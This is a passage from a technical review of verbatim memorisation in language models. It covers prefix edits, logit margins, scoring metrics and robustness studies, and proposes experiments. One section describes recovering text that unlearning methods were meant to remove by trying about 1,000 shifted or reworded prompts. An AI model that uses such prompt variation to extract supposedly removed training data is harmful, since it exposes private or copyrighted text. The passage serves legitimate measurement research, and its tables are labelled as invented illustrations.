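If recall depends on features that several tokens help create, more than one prefix should be able to trigger it. In the Harry Potter example, Pythia 6.9B still completed the memorised line when the couple lived at number ten, or on Oak Street, or when their name was "Slytherin" and their house number was twenty-one. It failed when their name was "Kingsley" and the rest of the prompt was unchanged. Several prompts work, but no simple rule separates them from those that fail.

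Tests on GPT-Neo 125M after attempts to remove memorised text support this. Huang and colleagues used three removal methods: gradient ascent (training the model to make the passage less likely), Stoehr and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning of 0.1% of weights, and pruning 0.1% of neurons. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Shifted prompts either included up to 20 more tokens of the passage or kept only its last part. Reworded prompts replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average length of the exact match in tokens, using each passage's best result among the altered prompts.

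| Removal method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the gain as 10 to 15 tokens, though the averages in the table differ by 7 to 16. For the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Pruning was harder to get around, but it often made the model produce repetitive text.

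One passage is a notice on unpublished opinions from the California courts. After gradient ascent, the model diverged from it partway through the number of a court rule. When given a longer prompt that included more of that number, the model finished the passage correctly. This is the reverse of a changed token causing errors in later tokens, because the longer prompt supplies the correct text where the model had gone wrong. The model also recovered the passage when the opening words "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED" became "stay PUBLISHED", a clumsy substitution that left the end of the prompt unchanged.

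These figures don't measure how often an altered prompt works, because they compare one original prompt with the best of about 1,000 others. If only 1 in 200 altered prompts led to recall, and each worked independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed would be over 99%. The extended prompts also contain some of the text the model is supposed to recall. The safe conclusion is that several prefixes can lead to the same recall, so blocking one doesn't block the others. Satvaty and colleagues found a milder form of this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where many passages remained extractable whether or not another document came before the prefix.

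### Small models and inserted text

Most of the evidence from swaps comes from a 160-million-parameter model. The check on the 6.9-billion-parameter model covered swaps with random text, but not swaps between a treatment and a control model. Larger models memorise more and may rely on different kinds of memory. In a study of Pythia models by Prashanth and colleagues, sequences that were neither heavily duplicated nor simple patterns made up 4.5% of the memorised text at 70 million parameters and 11.3% at 12 billion. Ordinary language modelling might explain less of the recall of such sequences.

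Inserted texts also differ from the sign-up forms and notices in GPT-Neo's memorised set. They appeared at regular intervals during the treatment models' short period of extra training, in windows of 256 tokens instead of Pythia's usual 2,048. A web form may occur in many slightly different versions throughout training, which could give the model more ways to recognise it. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, is closer to normal training. Its developers inserted each text between 0 and 256 times during pretraining.

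The prefix still matters when recall depends on many of its tokens. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Even these models needed the text before the gap for verbatim recall.

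## Errors in locating the token and in comparing robustness

When one edit stops recall, the edited token may not be the only cause. The replacement token, a weak point in the continuation or the way EM is calculated may also contribute. The same problems affect comparisons of how easily memorised and ordinary text can be disrupted, and published results on this question seem to conflict.

### Effects of the replacement token

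Replacing a token at random removes one cue and inserts another. The inserted token may have influenced one of the altered outputs that Stoehr and colleagues print. The passage is the sign-up form for Take Action Now, a newsletter from the magazine *The Nation*. Its prefix ends with "Sign up for Take Action Now and get", and the true continuation starts "three actions in your inbox every week". After the replacement, the model produced "03 in your inbox every week".

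The paper doesn't print the edited prefix, but "03" is an odd continuation of "and get". It would be more natural if the random token were the start of a year or some other number. The change at the start of the output would then be weak evidence about the token that the edit removed.

An experimenter can separate the two effects by comparing random tokens and similar words with neutral words, which fit the grammar and don't introduce a new subject. For example, replacing "email" with "home" in "Please enter a valid email address" still leaves an ordinary request. The table gives invented figures for the share of replacements at each of three positions that stop recall.

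| Position | Random tokens | Similar words | Neutral words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 95% | Recall needs the exact token |
| B | 95% | 10% | 90% | Recall needs the meaning, but not the exact token |
| C | 40% | 5% | 5% | Some random tokens disrupt recall, but it doesn't need the original token |

With only one random draw, position C has a 40% chance of looking like a trigger. If 20 of the 50 prefix positions behaved like C, one pass over the prefix would produce about eight false triggers. Randomly replacing a nearby function word, such as "a" or "the", provides a baseline. If this stops recall as often as replacing the suspected trigger does, the suspected token probably isn't special.

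### Thin margins late in the passage

The logit margin at an output step $t$ is the difference between the two highest logits:

$$m_t = z_{t,(1)} - z_{t,(2)}$$

The margin is the difference in log-probability between the model's most probable token and the runner-up. At a margin of 6, the top token is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up, but at 0.2 it is only 1.2 times as probable. If an edit makes another token the most probable at any step, greedy decoding chooses that token instead.

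Suppose a memorised passage has a margin of 6.0 at the 3rd generated token, 0.2 at the 41st, and large margins everywhere else. Edit A replaces a comma near the start of the prefix. Edit B removes a word that strongly supports the 3rd token. A negative margin means that the correct token now scores lower than its rival. The last column gives the total rise in loss at the two tokens, assuming that each has only one rival with a non-negligible probability.

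| Edit | Margin at 3rd token | Margin at 41st token | EM | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.2 | 50 | – |
| A | 5.9 | −0.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.36 |

Edit A barely changed the model's predictions, while edit B removed most of the probability from one of them. NLL ranks the two edits correctly here, but EM changes only with the comma, which is a good reason to report both.

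The probability of such a change depends heavily on the margin. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats the effect of compressing a model as random noise on its logits. If each logit receives independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the top two tokens swap places is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m_t}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

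where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a margin of 0.2 gives a 44% chance of a swap. In GPT-2 XL, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* found average margins of 2.02 on non-memorised text and 7.68 on memorised text. At those margins, the chances are about 8% and less than 1 in 10 million. A typical token of memorised text is therefore very secure, but one thin margin is enough to end an exact match.

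Measuring the margin with the unedited prefix, at the position where the output first changes after an edit, can reveal this problem. Another check is to edit tokens that should have nothing to do with recall. If many of these edits first change the output at the same position, the weakness is in the continuation, and the edited tokens may have little in common except that changing them caused a small disturbance. Satvaty and colleagues saw a similar result when they added documents before the prefix, which mainly affected passages already close to the threshold for extraction.

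The "email" result needs this check too, because the form's high NLL suggests that some of its margins are small. Stoehr and colleagues don't report the margin at the first changed token. If it was small, "email" may have contributed less to recall than the fall of 45 suggests.

### Changes without an edit

Even an unedited prefix can produce different continuations on different runs. Greedy decoding is repeatable only if the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time, because very small rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger.

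Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same prompts in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49 to 100% of prompts gave different outputs. On the smallest model, outputs diverged for 59 of 100 maths problems. The median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where they diverged, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in BF16. At matching points in outputs that agreed, the median was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in the model's layers was about the same in both groups, so whether outputs diverged depended much more on the margin than on the size of the error.

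A single changed token often altered the rest of the answer. Of the 59 diverging pairs, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens. An edit that shifts the logits slightly could change a memorised continuation just as much.

Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that changing the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together, could also change the tokens chosen by greedy decoding. Fine-tuning the model to have larger margins reduced such changes by 35%, but the median margin at the remaining ones was still 0.125. In prefix perturbation, it is natural to run the unedited prefix alone and the 50 edited versions as a batch. Some of the apparent effects of the edits could then come from the difference in batch size.

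Running the unedited prefix in the same batch and number format as the edited ones helps avoid mistaking rounding differences for effects of the edits. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic is safer still, because Sindiramutty measured rounding effects 8,192 times smaller there than in FP16. If the output from the unedited prefix also changes between formats, edits that first change the output at the same position are weak evidence of a trigger.

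### Outputs that rejoin the training text

In the Take Action Now form, the edited prefix has an EM of 0 because the first generated token is wrong. But after "03", the printed output matches the training text word for word, from the thanks for signing up to the closing line about reader support. The altered output that begins "icon.com", for the TIME newsletter, is an entirely different text and also has an EM of 0, so EM can't distinguish between losing two words and losing the whole passage.

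The model may have copied part of the recovered text from its prompt. The prefix opens with the same invitation to sign up, including the words "in your inbox every week". The subscription offer and the closing line are not in the prefix, so the model is more likely to have recalled them.

The memorisation score only partly solves the problem, because it falls sharply when the output gains or loses a token, which shifts the later text.

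*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* uses two distances that treat such a shift differently. The Hamming distance counts the positions where two texts of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. Suppose "three" and "actions" are one token each. If "03" is two tokens, both distances are 2. If "03" is one token, the Hamming distance could be nearly 50, but the Levenshtein distance would be at most 3, for one substitution, one deletion and one extra token at the end.

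EM is still useful for finding where the output first differs from the training text, and Levenshtein distance measures how much of the text is lost. If both are large, the model reproduced most of the passage before losing the rest. If both are small, the model made an early mistake and then returned to the training text, which shows that the later text didn't depend on the tokens that changed.

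The choice of score also affects which passages count as memorised before any edit. Given a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B greedily generated a near copy that failed the exact-match test. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 14.8% probability of generating that near copy and a 14.3% probability of generating the exact text. These two continuations and one other near copy had a combined probability of 35.8%. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting near copies raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%.

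A disturbance can also turn exact copies into close ones. Zhang, Shang and Li weakened recall in Pythia 2.8B by adjusting its activations wherever a detector responded strongly. At their weakest setting, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8% of outputs, while inexact outputs with very similar meaning rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Counting only exact matches would exaggerate how much the intervention removed.

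### Comparison with a less exposed model

NLL avoids the first-mismatch problem because it scores every true token in its true context, but it also rises when an edit makes the text harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. Zhang, Shang and Li's excess log-likelihood, $\omega_t$, helps because it subtracts the log-probability that a less exposed reference model gives the same token. They used it to find positions linked to recall, but an experimenter could also use it to evaluate prefix edits by computing $\omega_t$ before and after an edit, giving both models the same prefix. The table shows two invented edits that reduce the target model's log-probability for a true token by the same amount.

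| Edited token | Target model: before / after | Reference model: before / after | $\omega_t$: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the prefix | −0.1 / −2.1 | −1.5 / −3.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Rare earlier word | −0.1 / −2.1 | −1.5 / −1.7 | 1.4 / −0.4 |

Replacing the last word worsens both models' predictions equally, probably because the edit makes the sentence harder to continue in general. There is better evidence that the rare word supports recall, because replacing it mainly worsens the predictions of the model that has learned the passage.

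The score must be tested separately, because a difference between two models could have many causes. Zhang, Shang and Li therefore measured how much more probable each token became when its sequence was in the training data. Scores from two versions of Pythia 2.8B identified the tokens with large gains in Pythia 6.9B with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The target model's confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.48. When invented sequences were planted in the training data, the excess likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.99.

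In natural text from the Pile, tokens with a positive score were 7.7 times as likely as other tokens to be part of a 20-token verbatim match. In a small test on predictable text that the model hadn't seen, a confidence threshold set to detect 90% of memorised cases wrongly flagged 16.5% of the text samples, while excess likelihood flagged none.

Positions with positive scores don't necessarily form a continuous memorised stretch. In a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on maths problems, runs of positive scores averaged 1.64 tokens, and 60.8% were a single token long. The score is better suited to finding individual tokens that need extra knowledge than to marking where a memorised passage begins and ends.

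Results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. As the reference saw more of the tested sequences, the likelihood that a positive token coincided with a verbatim match fell from 36.9 to 1.4 times that of other tokens, and the score's ability to separate memorised from other sequences fell from 0.92 to 0.49. A copy of the target with added noise was also a poor reference, with a result of 0.58 compared with 1.00 for models that hadn't seen the sequences. The target and reference also need compatible tokenisers. GPT-2 is a natural reference for GPT-Neo because it has the same tokeniser and different training data, although that data may include copies of widely used web forms.

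Even with a good reference, Zhang, Shang and Li warn that a high score may reflect legitimate learning. Averaged over texts from any distribution $q$, the total score for a sequence is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[S] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $S$ is the sum of $\omega_t$ over the sequence. This is positive whenever the target model fits that kind of text better than the reference does. A model that has learned more chemistry will have positive scores on new chemistry papers as well as on papers it has memorised. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the passage would reduce this problem.

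### Three results on robustness

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether memorised text is easier or harder to disrupt than other text. The table compares the three main results.

| Study | Disturbance | Comparison | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues, 2024 | One random token in the prefix | Memorised and non-memorised passages | EM of the greedy output | Memorised passages changed less |
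| Lasy and colleagues, 2025 | Patching a small circuit | Blocking recall and inducing it | Whether one memorised token ranked first | Blocking was easier |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Noise at the first layer | Memorised and unmemorised sequences | Similarity of internal activations | Memorised sequences recovered less |

Lasy and colleagues say that their result contradicts the 2024 finding, but the two experiments made different comparisons. The earlier one found that edits changed memorised passages less than non-memorised ones. Lasy and colleagues found that it is easier to stop recall than to start it. Both can be true, because the second finding does not compare memorised text with non-memorised text. To contradict the earlier result, they would have had to apply equally strong patches to non-memorised text and show that it survived better.

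They also describe memorised passages as resisting changes to the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. But in the 2024 experiment, training only those weights removed memorised passages more effectively than training all the weights. The paper's abstract describes memorised text as harder to unlearn, which may explain the confusion.

The types of text also differed. The 2024 set contained a lot of code and standard forms, while Lasy and colleagues built their circuits from Wikipedia biographies. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. In Pythia 12B, structural text such as code made up 74.3% of fully memorised sequences without noise and 91.1% at the highest noise level. If noise only removed sequences from the memorised set, structural sequences were about 3.5 times as likely as the others to remain in it. The pattern was much weaker in OLMo 3, where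 the structural share hardly changed in the larger model.

### Noise inside the model

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer of 20 models. For a stream $H$, the disturbed version was

$$\tilde{H} = H + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ (\alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(H))^2 I\right)$$

RMS is the root mean square of all entries in the stream, and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Unlike a token edit, the noise disturbs every position at once. They then measured the cosine similarity between each layer's activations with and without noise.

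Similarity fell in the early layers and generally rose again later, so the models corrected part of the disturbance, though less of it for memorised sequences. The MLP outputs were more similar to the undisturbed outputs with memorised text than with other text in early layers, but less similar in late ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that exact recall relies on sensitive pathways that the models can't fully repair.

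This is reasonable evidence that noise changes the internal processing of memorised text more. It doesn't show that the output changes more, because cosine similarity doesn't directly measure which token ranks first. Chen and colleagues also found that noise shifted the distribution of memorisation scores downwards, but unmemorised sequences already score 0, so their scores can't fall. A fair comparison would have to measure how much of the continuation each model produces without noise remains when noise is added.

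The size of the noise also complicates comparisons of robustness. Chen and colleagues attribute the low robustness of Pythia and StarCoder partly to their larger residual streams, which receive more noise in absolute terms. That can't be the whole explanation, because the noise is proportional to the stream. However, a few extreme entries could make the noise large relative to the rest. If 99 entries have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, the RMS is about 10, and even the lowest setting would add noise as large as a typical entry.

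### Large margins and sensitive pathways

Larger logit margins could explain why memorised text can be more sensitive inside the model but more stable in the output. Suppose a disturbance lowers the margin of a memorised token by 4, from 7.7 to 3.7, and the margin of an ordinary token by 2.5, from 2.0 to −0.5. The memorised token's margin falls further, but only the ordinary token changes, because its margin drops below zero.

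*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* shows this difference in sensitivity. Removing selected attention heads from GPT-2 XL cut the average margin from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text and from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Memorised text still had more than twice the average margin of other text.

Yet the number of sequences that the model could reproduce from 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. An exact match requires all 32 generated tokens to be correct, so if failures were independent, a failure rate of just over 7% per token would cause this fall. The average margin doesn't show the few small margins that end a match, so it can make memorised text look robust even when the model can no longer reproduce the whole passage.

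Margins may also explain much of the 2024 result. If the memorised passages had larger margins, a random edit would have been less likely to change the model's output, whatever mechanism produced that output. If so, highly predictable text that the model hasn't memorised should also be robust. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* recommends comparing memorised text with other text of similar predictability, which none of the three studies in the table did.

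### A fragile trigger and spread-out storage

Lasy and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the results. In their account, a small circuit triggers recall of the memorised text, but the text itself is stored widely across the model, so it is hard to change even though the trigger is easy to disrupt. They suggest that safeguards against memorisation might therefore work better if they target the trigger.

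This proposal could explain why a small patch stops recall while many other changes to the weights leave it intact. It explains the token edits less well. Editing the prefix changes the information that reaches the supposed trigger, but not the weights. If the trigger were fragile, such edits should have disrupted memorised passages especially easily, but Stoehr and colleagues found the opposite. The proposal can still work if the trigger accepts many alternative cues, so that losing one token rarely matters, but depends on a few internal connections that a patch can break. That is a more specific claim than the one Lasy and colleagues make.

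A direct test would use a pair like the treatment and control models of Huang, Yang and Potts, of which only one saw the chosen passages. The experiment could then apply token edits, circuit patches and internal noise to the same passages:

1. Adjust each disturbance until it changes the output for ordinary text about half the time. For token edits, this could mean changing more tokens. The three disturbances are then roughly equal in strength.
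2. Apply each one before the first memorised token, and separately after the model has received the first ten true tokens of the continuation. Compare tokens with similar margins at the two points.
3. Measure how much of each model's own undisturbed output survives, using Levenshtein distance as well as EM.
4. Where an early disturbance stops recall, supply the first few true tokens, remove the disturbance from later steps and see whether the model continues the passage.

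If recall has a fragile trigger, disturbances should stop it much more often at the start than ten tokens later, and supplying the first few tokens should restore much of the rest. The difference between the two points should be smaller in continuations by the model that never saw the passage. If the difference disappears once the margins match, the trigger may just be a small margin at the first memorised token.

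Testing for spread-out storage requires changing the weights. The experimenter could set increasingly large groups of weights to zero and measure the loss on each true token, always supplying the correct earlier text. If storage is spread out, the loss should rise gradually, and different groups should affect different tokens. If zeroing one small group removes nearly the whole passage while the model still predicts other text normally, storage is probably more concentrated than Lasy and colleagues suggest. That group could also be part of the trigger, so the test should include the steps after the model has received ten true tokens, when it should no longer need to start recall.
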